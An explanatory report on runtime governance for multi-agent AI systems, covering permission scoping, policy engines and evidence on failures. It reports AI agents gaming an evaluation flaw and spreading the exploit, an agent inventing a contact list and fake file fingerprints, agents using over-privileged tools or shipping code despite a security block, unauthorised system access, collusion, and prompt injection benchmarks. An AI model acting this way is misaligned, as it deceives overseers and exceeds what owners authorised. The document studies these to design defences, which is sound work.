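# Runtime governance layers for multi-agent AI systems and the evidence on whether they work

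## What a runtime governance layer is and what it should prevent

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a software tool such as a file editor or a payment service, and observes the result. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or a lead agent, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A runtime governance layer is the set of controls outside the models that permit, block, monitor or record what the agents do while they run. The word "runtime" distinguishes these controls from model training and pre-release testing.

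Companies so far use groups of AI agents in fairly narrow ways. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, conducted for the Australian government. By mid-2026, coding tools were launching worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel, but the researchers had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect different agents across business functions.

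### One request, from plan to result

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant chatbot for a flight to Sydney next week for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot works out that it can look up the dates and venue on the web, then hands the job to a booking agent in a sentence of plain text. The sentence is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent assumes, as is usually the case, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. It then issues a tool call, a request that the booking software buy a particular ticket. The purchase goes through, the confirmation passes back up the chain, and the contractor has a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

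Developers could have attached a control at any of five points. First, before the request arrived, they could have set the booking agent's permission scope (the tools, data and arguments it may use) to allow only economy fares for contractors. Second, they could have controlled the message between the agents. In the corrected version that Reid and colleagues describe, the chatbot fills in a form with named fields, and the booking agent stops and asks if the departure airport is blank. Third, a rule could have refused the purchase at the action boundary, after the model proposed the tool call and before separate software carried it out. Fourth, a check could have compared the returned ticket with what the contractor asked for, too late to prevent the purchase but perhaps early enough to cancel it. Fifth, the system could have kept a record throughout, which would not have stopped the purchase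 but is needed to tell afterwards which agent supplied the wrong airport.

### Rules inside and outside the model

The simplest control is a prompt-only rule, an instruction to the agent such as "never book business class for contractors." The model processes the rule along with everything else in its context and usually complies, but if it doesn't, nothing stops the purchase. An enforced rule sits in software outside the model and blocks the prohibited tool call whatever the model outputs. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) argue that written prohibitions do not bind agents that have an incentive to break them. They found that a prompt-only ban on collusion had no reliable effect in simulated markets.

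Software can enforce a rule only if someone has expressed it as a test. It can enforce "No business class" by checking one field of the tool call. "Book what this traveller needs" can't be checked that way, so developers will keep putting such rules in prompts or asking another model to judge them.

Controls also differ in when they act. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from older research on multi-agent systems between regimentation, which blocks a forbidden action before it occurs, and sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. Reid and colleagues group governance measures by function. Prevention controls interrupt the path to a failure, and recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit the damage. Both depend on foundations such as agent identity and logging, and assurance activities test whether these measures work.

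Qin and colleagues tested how well a runtime governance layer prevents and detects violations, using 1,000 randomised trials of an agent controlling a simulated robot. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before execution, and rival guardrails that also filtered actions beforehand did about as well. Once an action was running, the layer detected 61.3% of violations, while the rivals detected none, and it cut the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. These percentages come from one agent in a simulator and do not carry over to groups of agents. The gap between prevention and detection is still instructive, because software can compare a proposed action with a rule, but a monitor has to infer from a stream of readings that something has begun to go wrong.

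### Self-undermining behaviour

A runtime governance layer should prevent self-undermining behaviour, in which a group of agents defeats its assigned goal or destroys what it needs to reach that goal. This is a working definition, since researchers classify the same events as miscoordination, collusion, cascading failure or misalignment, and the boundary with ordinary poor work is blurred. Behaviour can be self-undermining whatever the agents intend, but it has to be judged against the owner's goal, because the same act can serve one owner and betray another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of withholding information, which is loyalty in a negotiating agent and a failure in a compliance agent that covers something up.

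Four kinds of failure recur in the literature. The simplest is an error that spreads because one agent outputs something false and the next treats it as valid input. Reid and colleagues say this gets worse when agents run on the same model, and so share its blind spots, or when models are trained to be agreeable, and so tend to move towards what their peers have already said. They cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the agents' errors were independent.

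Agents can also settle on a joint strategy that defeats their owner's goal, as when trading agents divide a market instead of competing in it. Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, observed collusion-like coordination and argue that such group behaviour cannot be reduced to the behaviour of individual agents. It is unclear how readily agents collude when their instructions don't suggest it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues build on an earlier experiment in which agents divided markets without being told to collude, but Shekkizhar and colleagues saw no collusion in their simulated markets unless the prompt suggested it.

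A runtime governance layer should also prevent agents from destroying needed resources or acting outside their scope. For example, an agent might delete the database its own task depends on. In a software-release scenario run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent with a security role flagged a package as malicious and returned a verdict of "block", but the release agent shipped the code anyway because nothing enforced the verdict. They also cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents accessed another company's systems without authorisation.

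The remaining kind is interference with the check on the agents' own work. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library, where all agents could see every successful submission, and later through direct messages. Some agents that had held back at first adopted it under competitive pressure, while others challenged the cheating without prompting from people. The agents had a channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. The exploit spread between agents much as a false statement does, so the four kinds overlap in practice.

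### The invented contact list

A well-documented case of a spreading error comes from the AI Village. This project gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four agents involved in the error were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

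AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts that o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, even though several people in the chat told them repeatedly that the file had never existed. At one point Opus "rebuilt" the list from its own mailbox, which produced the addresses of the agents and the help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a model-written summary that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says the episode took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents ran for about two hours a day, so this was roughly all their running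 time over the four days.

Correction failed for a long time. One organiser told the agents that one of them had probably made up some supposedly lost sign-ups and that all of them had then recorded the item to memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such an entry becomes hard to correct. Within a session, an agent can check it against its action log. After enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given.

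Most controls would have had little to act on. A policy engine (software that tests each proposed action against written rules) would have allowed both the search and the new file, because every agent had permission to search the shared drive and creating an empty file is harmless. The message was a better place to intervene. If the handoff format had required a working link for any file an agent mentions, o3 would have had to leave that field blank. A person or program checking a log of file operations would also have seen that no such file existed before Sonnet made one.

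The damage was also limited. The agents gave up on the list, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco for the reading. The organisers removed o3 from the Village after months of similar episodes, and Tekofsky reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. She rightly calls the Village an existence proof rather than a controlled experiment. It had one running copy of each model and no repeat runs, so it shows that a group can do this but not how often.

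### How often groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a widely quoted attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Six experts read 150 execution traces from five software frameworks, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and derived categories of failure from them without a prior list. Three annotators then labelled sample traces independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes. OpenAI's o1 model then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In validation against human labels, o1 had caught 77% of the failures that people marked.

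The published failure modes add up to about 44% of failures from system design, 32% between agents and 24% in verifying the result. Some later texts put failures between agents at 37%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 36.94% and refers to a set of about 200 traces, apparently an earlier edition of the data. Even 32% may overstate the failures that depend on agents interacting, because the largest component, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's stated reasoning and its action, which an agent working alone could also produce. Without it, 19% remains for failures such as derailed tasks, unasked questions and ignored input.

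The shares come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation and should not be read as current rates. The intervention results remain more relevant because they show that better organisation helped even when the model stayed the same. Cemri and colleagues added a check of the result against the overall objective to ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, and task success improved by 15.6% with GPT-4o unchanged.

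Shekkizhar and colleagues published newer evidence in October 2026, from more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Their agents act for different people or organisations and hold private information, so the setting is looser than a team under one orchestrator. The researchers identified 20 failure modes. Most strikingly, no agent in any trace went back to a source on its own initiative to check a peer's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. Agents checked claims when the protocol forced them to. The missing check in the 2025 contact list case was therefore not peculiar to o3 and the other agents involved. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case, in which later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without verifying that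 the earlier evidence had any substance.

Shekkizhar and colleagues claim that these failures occur but not how often, so their work gives no newer figure to replace the 32%. Failures are also hard to count. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and models that judge the same run can disagree about why it failed. This disagreement may also affect the reliability of o1's labels.

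### Why resistance to attack is a different property

Many benchmarks for agent safety test agents against an adversary. In AgentDojo, for instance, testers plant a hostile instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email, and count how often the agent carries it out. A defence can score well by keeping trusted instructions apart from untrusted content, or by verifying who sent a message.

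Neither measure would have prevented the false claim about the contact list, which came from a legitimate member of the group, through the intended channel, during the assigned task. A group can therefore defeat its own purpose even if it is hard to manipulate from outside. Visitors to the Village also distracted the agents from their goal by posting texts about AI "liberation", and a filter on outside input might have helped with that.

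A tester who plants an attack knows what a violation will look like and can count violations automatically. When there is no attacker, someone has to compare the agents' conduct as a group with the owner's goal, often after the fact. An attack success rate also describes only runs that contain an attack, so it doesn't show what happens in ordinary runs. Some controls help in both cases. For example, a narrow permission scope limits the damage from an agent that has been misled or has made a mistake. But a developer who wants to claim that a control limits damage from mistakes has to test for that separately.

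### Four measures

The violation rate is the share of runs, or of actions, in which agents break a rule or undermine the goal. Rates per run and per action differ greatly, so a figure means little unless it specifies which was used. The miss rate is the share of real violations that a control lets through, so the 96.2% interception rate in the robot trials is a miss rate of 3.8%. The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that a control blocks. Task completion is the share of tasks that the group finishes to the required standard.

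Improving one of these measures can worsen another. A control that refuses every call has a miss rate of zero, but no tasks are completed. Suppose agents propose 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are violations. A control with a 5% miss rate and a 3% false denial rate would stop 19 violations but also block about 29 of the 980 legitimate calls, more than the number of violations it stops. If a task needs ten legitimate calls in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that none is wrongly blocked is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%.

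High task completion can hide violations. Shekkizhar and colleagues had two agents settle a claim over a service outage. The agents filed matching records for $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about what caused the outage.

Any of these figures should be reported with the group size. City St George's, University of London, reported in August 2026 that populations of agents with the same model and task can settle on opposite outcomes solely because one population is larger, so a violation rate measured in a group of five may not hold for a group of fifty.

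## Permission scoping: limiting what each agent can do

The booking agent in the flight example could buy a business-class ticket because nobody had restricted the fares it could choose. Permission scoping sets such restrictions before the agent acts. It applies the principle of least privilege, a rule from 1970s computer security that a user or program should have only the authority its task requires. These restrictions are useful for groups of agents because they hold whatever causes an agent to go wrong. An agent that has misread its instructions, acted on a false message or obeyed a planted one still can't delete a database it has no credential to reach.

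Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions at installation, while an agent has only a request in plain language. The paper's example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code management service. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context contains text from strangers.

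### Five levels of restriction

Suppose a company wants to email a renewal reminder to every customer whose contract ends in March. A lead agent has one agent find the customers and another email them. Developers can restrict these agents at five levels.

| Level | What it restricts | In the renewal task |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools appear in an agent's list | The records agent has no email tool |
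| Current step | Which of those tools the agent may call now | The email agent can draft but not send until the customer list is final |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Emails go only to addresses on that list |
| Returned data | How much a permitted call returns | Name, address and end date, not the whole customer file |
| Inheritance | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that checks dates can read them but not change them |

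*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) shows why an agent's permissions should depend on its current step. In the paper's example, an agent plans to calculate a total and then email the result. The software provides only the calculator during the first step, so a planted instruction can't make the agent send an email then. The paper also uses roles to set the outer limit on what an agent may do at any step.

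Developers can easily overlook the data a tool call returns, because the call itself looks harmless. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar. A narrow calendar tool can answer it, but so can a workspace-wide tool that also opens the user's email and files. Any data the tool returns stays in the agent's context after the permission has ended.

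### From task to expired credential

A fixed permission set has to cover every task an agent might receive, so it is too broad for most of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of access token, the assistant can access all of the user's repositories and use roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. To summarise the open issues in a single repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

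Task-based scoping replaces the fixed set with one derived for each task. It runs in five steps:

1. The task arrives, usually as text.
2. Software outside the agent derives a permission set from it, here "read issues in this repository".
3. A credential issuer creates a short-lived credential for that set. GitHub, for instance, can issue app tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.
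4. When the agent proposes a tool call, the service compares the call with the credential. An attempt to write code, or to read a second repository, fails.
5. The credential expires, or the issuer revokes it when the task ends.

Revoking a credential takes time in practice, because some software keeps cached copies and calls already under way will finish. A more serious difficulty is that the software has to predict which permissions a task will need from a description that may not mention them.

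### How accurately software can predict permissions

In September 2026, Noyan evaluated this prediction in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The study used 600 synthetic task descriptions from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of a list of 15. The system grants a permission only if it meets three conditions: it is on the list of everything the department may use (the role ceiling), a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no prohibition removes it. The few prohibitions each remove one permission from a dangerous pair, such as reading the database and sending external email. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the descriptions and tested on the other 100.

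Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, for a total of 31 points, and compared each arrangement with granting all of them. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the total. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving an average of 4.85 points per task, of which about half a point was unnecessary. Limiting permissions by task therefore removed far more than limiting them by role. However, the percentage also counts removed permissions that tasks needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

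Together, the ceiling and classifier denied 23% of tasks at least one permission they needed (95% interval about 16% to 32%, from a sample of 100). Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose Anthropic model, as the classifier. It withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The trained classifier's rates at the matching setting were 21% and 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit to block real work should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

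The prohibitions added nothing to the classifier's result. When Noyan removed the classifier, the prohibitions cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that blocked an agent only when it tried to use the second permission could avoid most of these denials, but it would need a record of earlier calls, which a policy engine would keep.

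No agent ran in the evaluation, so it measures how much authority agents would have held but gives no attack or violation rate. It also assumes that the task description is accurate, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much authority if someone tampers with the text. This assumption is less reliable in a multi-agent system, where a sub-agent's task description comes from another agent. If the lead agent mistakenly writes in the handoff that a job requires database access, the classifier may well grant it.

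### Products and research systems

Microsoft is selling a form of task-based scoping called Dynamic Permissions, which it announced on 19 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) explains that each agent has its own identity and receives only the authority that an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it. An agent can never obtain authority that its user lacks. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* gives the example of an agent that analyses accounting documents. The agent starts with no standing permissions instead of getting access to everything its employee can open.

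On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Registration adds an agent to a company's inventory but doesn't necessarily limit its permissions to a task, so this figure doesn't measure how well scoping works. Given Noyan's results, a buyer should ask how often scoping withholds a permission that the task needs.

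*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) summarises four systems that enforce scope outside the model and keep their guarantees whatever the model outputs. Progent applies written privilege policies to tool calls, and can narrow a policy automatically but needs approval to widen it. MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions and enforces the part that a task requires. AgenTRIM restricts which tools an agent can see at each step, and Conseca generates a policy for each task.

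Evidence about permission-scoping systems such as Progent and MiniScope applies only partly to groups of agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) places both in a line of work that concentrates on isolating agents, authorising tool calls and testing individual agents against adversaries. Such tests don't measure how often several agents, with no attacker among them, would misuse permissions they legitimately hold.

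Permission scoping is only part of a defence against attackers. Christodorescu and colleagues matched 11 real attacks on agent products to the security principles they violated. Excess privilege contributed to some of the attacks, including data theft through Microsoft Copilot, but uncontrolled information flow contributed to more.

### Excess authority within the permitted set

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use more authority than the task requires. Yang and colleagues found that six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, a result that later papers often repeat. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with one agent and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had unnecessary authority, such as writing directly to a database instead of using the normal form. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost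 connection. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Rates of over-privileged tool choice ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Most of these choices came after a narrower tool had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. In one Qwen model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

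The owner had authorised all six tools, so an enforcement system would have allowed all of these choices. The owner could withhold the powerful tools, but only if no task needs them. The scenarios also involve single agents and deliberately induced errors, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to ordinary work or to groups of agents.

### Making privilege part of planning

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose showing an agent what authority costs while it plans. In their scheme, which they call elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline and can lease more within limits that its owner has set. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute depends on the power of the permissions the agent holds above its baseline, with reading at 1, writing at 3 and administration at 9. The issuer multiplies the total by

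s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already touched. One such combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. Touching one part makes s equal to 1.5, and touching two makes it 3. The issuer refuses the third outright, whatever the remaining budget.

In one worked example, an agent has to repair failing code in a public repository. It is charged 1.5 units a minute for read access and 12 for read and write access, and the charge rises with repeated requests. The agent uses 93 units if it reads first and requests write access only when it knows the fix, compared with 240 if it takes both permissions for 20 minutes. These figures come from a simulation with chosen parameters, so they don't show whether real agents would limit their access to save units.

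Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested the simplest part of this idea in October 2026, without enforcing anything. They ran eight models on the 544 scenarios. In some runs they added a label such as "write, cost 3/10" to the end of each tool's description. In others they instructed the model to prefer the least powerful tool, or did both. The table gives their results for five of the models, as percentages of scenarios. "Early use" means the agent called a powerful tool before trying every narrow one. "Safe finish" means it completed the task without any powerful tool.

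| Model | Early use: no signal | Early use: label | Early use: label and instruction | Safe finish: no signal | Safe finish: label | Safe finish: label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
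| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Privilege labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. For example, when Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article with neither labels nor the instruction, it tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools and got an error from each before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which worked. A neutral label giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the information about privilege itself has an effect.

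Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached, but with no signal it completed only 19.9% of tasks because it usually tried each narrow tool once and then stopped to report the errors. An owner may still prefer this to a needless database override. Labels and an instruction take almost no effort to add, but they leave enough cases of overreach that enforcement outside the model is still necessary.

### What a sub-agent may inherit

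When an agent delegates, the permissions it passes on should be a subset of its own:

A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(parent).

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that authority in a well-formed system only shrinks as it passes from the person through the orchestrator to the sub-agents.

In the renewal task, suppose the lead agent is allowed to read customer records, read contracts and email existing customers. It creates a sub-agent to find the March renewals, and the sub-agent requests permission to read customer records and export the whole database. The issuer grants only the requested permissions that the lead agent also has, so the sub-agent can read customer records but can't export the database. Any helper the sub-agent creates can receive at most that one permission.

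The rule fails if the sub-agent already has a standing credential for exports. The lead agent could then get an export by asking the sub-agent for one, even though neither the lead agent nor its user has the right to it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the service has to check both whether the sub-agent's credential is valid and who the sub-agent is acting for.

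The subset rule doesn't limit combined quantities, such as total spending. If a lead agent may spend $500 and gives each of three sub-agents the same limit, each sub-agent satisfies the rule, but together they can spend $1,500. The elastic scheme avoids this by attaching one budget to the whole line of delegation, so sub-agents draw on their parent's allowance. Surapani and colleagues note that branches of delegation can also merge, and an agent that works for two parents could accumulate permissions that neither parent holds in full. The issuer therefore has to apply the subset rule to each task, rather than once to each agent.

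### Harmless permissions that combine

In the renewal task, one agent can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, while the other can send external email but can't open the records. Each has a sensible scope, and both scopes are subsets of the lead agent's. But if the first agent can send the second a message, customer data can leave the company, even without an attacker or bad intent. The records agent might include a customer's payment history in its handoff as helpful context, and the email agent might paste it into the reminder.

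Noyan's prohibition on combining database access with external email would not catch this if the software checked each agent separately, since neither agent holds both permissions. Parisel instead calculates what an agent could bring about through others. Let A(V) be the actions that agent V may take. The effective set of agent U is then

E(U) = ⋃ A(V), over U itself and every agent V that U can influence, directly or through others.

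For the records agent, E contains both reading records and sending email. Two agents count as linked if they can message each other or if one can write to a place the other reads. Parisel treats message channels as two-way even when tasks flow in one direction, because returned results can influence the agent that requested them.

A company can run this analysis before deployment, from its permission lists and a map of who can reach whom. It can flag three kinds of risky combination:

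- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that would receive the access.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that approves it.
- A chain of influence connects areas that company policy keeps apart, such as customer data and public communication.

The calculation takes little compute. With n agents and at most m actions each, it requires at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons, or 980,000 for 50 agents with 20 actions each.

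Deciding which links to count is harder. Parisel keeps a link only if the agents' actions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the company hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering meet one level below the top, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Parisel uses this distance as the threshold. Two equally sensitive resources within Finance are about 0.055 apart. If the customer records and the outgoing email belonged to the same department, the link between their agents would fall below the threshold and the analysis would not flag it.

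A lower threshold would restore the link, but it could also make the analysis flag too much. If every agent can message every other, each agent's effective set becomes the union of all permissions, and the analysis flags almost everything. It also doesn't distinguish what agents are likely to do together from what they could do. It is most useful for finding a few connections that deserve a closer check, though nobody has yet shown how well it does this in a real company.

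Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list how to limit combined authority among the main unsolved problems. The elastic scheme partly addresses this. A session that has touched sensitive data stays marked after its permission ends, and its sub-agents inherit the mark. If a session has handled both customer data and untrusted text, its sub-agents therefore can't obtain an outgoing channel. The mark does not follow data passed to an unrelated agent with a different owner, so the issuer has no basis for refusing that agent permission to send the data on.

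## Policy engines: checking each action against written rules

Permission scoping leaves an agent free to use its permissions in any order and for any reason. A policy engine also checks each action before it runs, and its rules can take into account what this agent and others did earlier. For example, an airline could let an agent cancel reservations but block a cancellation if the customer has already taken one of the flights.

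### One decision at the action boundary

τ²-bench, a test suite of simulated customer service work, includes an airline with a long written policy on bookings, refunds and cancellations. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, turned that policy into rules for an engine. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight booked by accident:

1. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool, with the reservation number as its argument.
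2. Code wrapped around the tool intercepts the call and holds it. It attaches proof of the agent's identity, such as a certificate, which the engine verifies.
3. The engine gathers facts. Earlier tool results show the fare class, the time of booking and whether the airline cancelled a flight. The conversation shows the customer's reason and whether the customer confirmed the request.
4. The engine evaluates the rules. The agent must have looked up the reservation and obtained confirmation. The booking must also meet one of four conditions: a business-class fare, a flight the airline cancelled, insurance that covers the reason, or a purchase in the last 24 hours. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the engine refuses whatever the other facts.
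5. The engine returns allow or deny. Some engines can also return ask, which pauses the action until a person decides.
6. If the answer is deny, the tool never runs. The agent receives the reason, often with a suggested next step, and can offer the customer something else.

The model doesn't evaluate the rules, so the same facts always produce the same answer. The facts are less certain because, although fare class comes from a database, software has to extract the customer's reason from a conversation, and customers in the benchmark rephrase their reasons when an agent refuses.

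### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of what such a decision needs. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. P is its path, meaning the steps it has completed with their inputs and outputs. s\* is the proposed action. Σ is a record the organisation keeps across all its agents, such as which agents have read which confidential data. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

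Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on the agent's earlier actions, such as a ban on external email from an agent that has read customer data. The order of those actions can also matter. In a coding example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent may publish code only if a security scan has passed since its latest edit, and the call to publish doesn't show whether one has.

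Other rules need Σ because no single agent's path contains the violation. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The reply may contain related trading information, which would leave the advisory agent holding both. Each agent stayed within its own permissions, so an engine can catch the problem only if it tracks both agents.

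For most rules, the engine can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it each time. The summary might include the highest sensitivity of any data accessed, whether a person has approved, and how many steps the agent has taken.

Several policies may apply to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

The engine then lets the action pass, steers the agent (for example with a hint or a request for approval), or blocks the action and ends the task. The stated goal is to maximise the value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a set limit.

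The probabilities are the weakest part of this account. The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent, and the risks from two policies that react to the same email usually aren't. The combined score also rises as policies are added. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64, which could block an action that no single policy would. Calibrating the scores would take a large set of past runs in which people had marked the real violations, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exist yet. Kyvvu, a company with which two of them are affiliated, treats the scores in its own engine as measures of severity. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. But Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be yes-or-no rules, which don't need calibration. For these, the account is useful because it shows which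 facts an engine must have to enforce a given rule.

### How FORGE follows influence between agents

FORGE, the engine that Palumbo and colleagues built, stores the history of all the agents as a graph. Other papers cite it as PCAS, its name in an earlier version of the paper.

FORGE represents each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows from each event to the events that depend on it. When a model writes a response, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input. When one agent messages another, the arrows continue into the second agent's history. Before an action runs, the engine examines every event the action depends on, directly or indirectly, across any number of agents.

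Developers write the rules in a language based on Datalog, in which each rule derives new facts from existing ones. Two short rules define dependence:

- Y depends on X if an arrow runs from X to Y.
- Z depends on X if Z depends on Y and an arrow runs from X to Y.

The engine applies the second rule repeatedly, so the two rules cover chains of any length, and evaluation always finishes. Progent, which enforces written privilege policies, can restrict a call's arguments but can't express conditions that link several calls or agents.

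An arrow in the graph means that an agent had some information in its context, whether or not the agent used it. The graph therefore overstates influence, which makes the policy engine less likely to miss violations but more likely to block actions the rules allow.

When agents run at the same time, the engine might decide before it has received the latest event. FORGE numbers each update to the graph and delays a decision until the engine has every update up to the proposed action. Kyvvu's engine allows a short lag in its shared record, and Kaptein and colleagues say the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once.

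### A separation-of-duty rule

Suppose one agent prepares invoices and another approves them, and the company forbids an agent from approving an invoice it prepared, either directly or through a helper. A rule that compares the preparer's name with the approver's would stop an agent from approving its own invoice, but not from asking a helper to approve it. Limiting the permissions a helper inherits doesn't prevent this if the helper already has its own right to approve.

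With a dependency graph, a developer could define the rule in four parts:

1. An event is influenced by the preparer if the preparer produced it or if it depends on another influenced event.
2. The invoice record is exempt, so influence does not pass through it.
3. An approval is independent if it comes from an agent with the approver role, depends on the invoice record and is not influenced by the preparer.
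4. The engine denies payment of an invoice that has no independent approval.

Without the exemption, the engine would reject every approval, because any honest approver has to read the invoice, which the preparer wrote.

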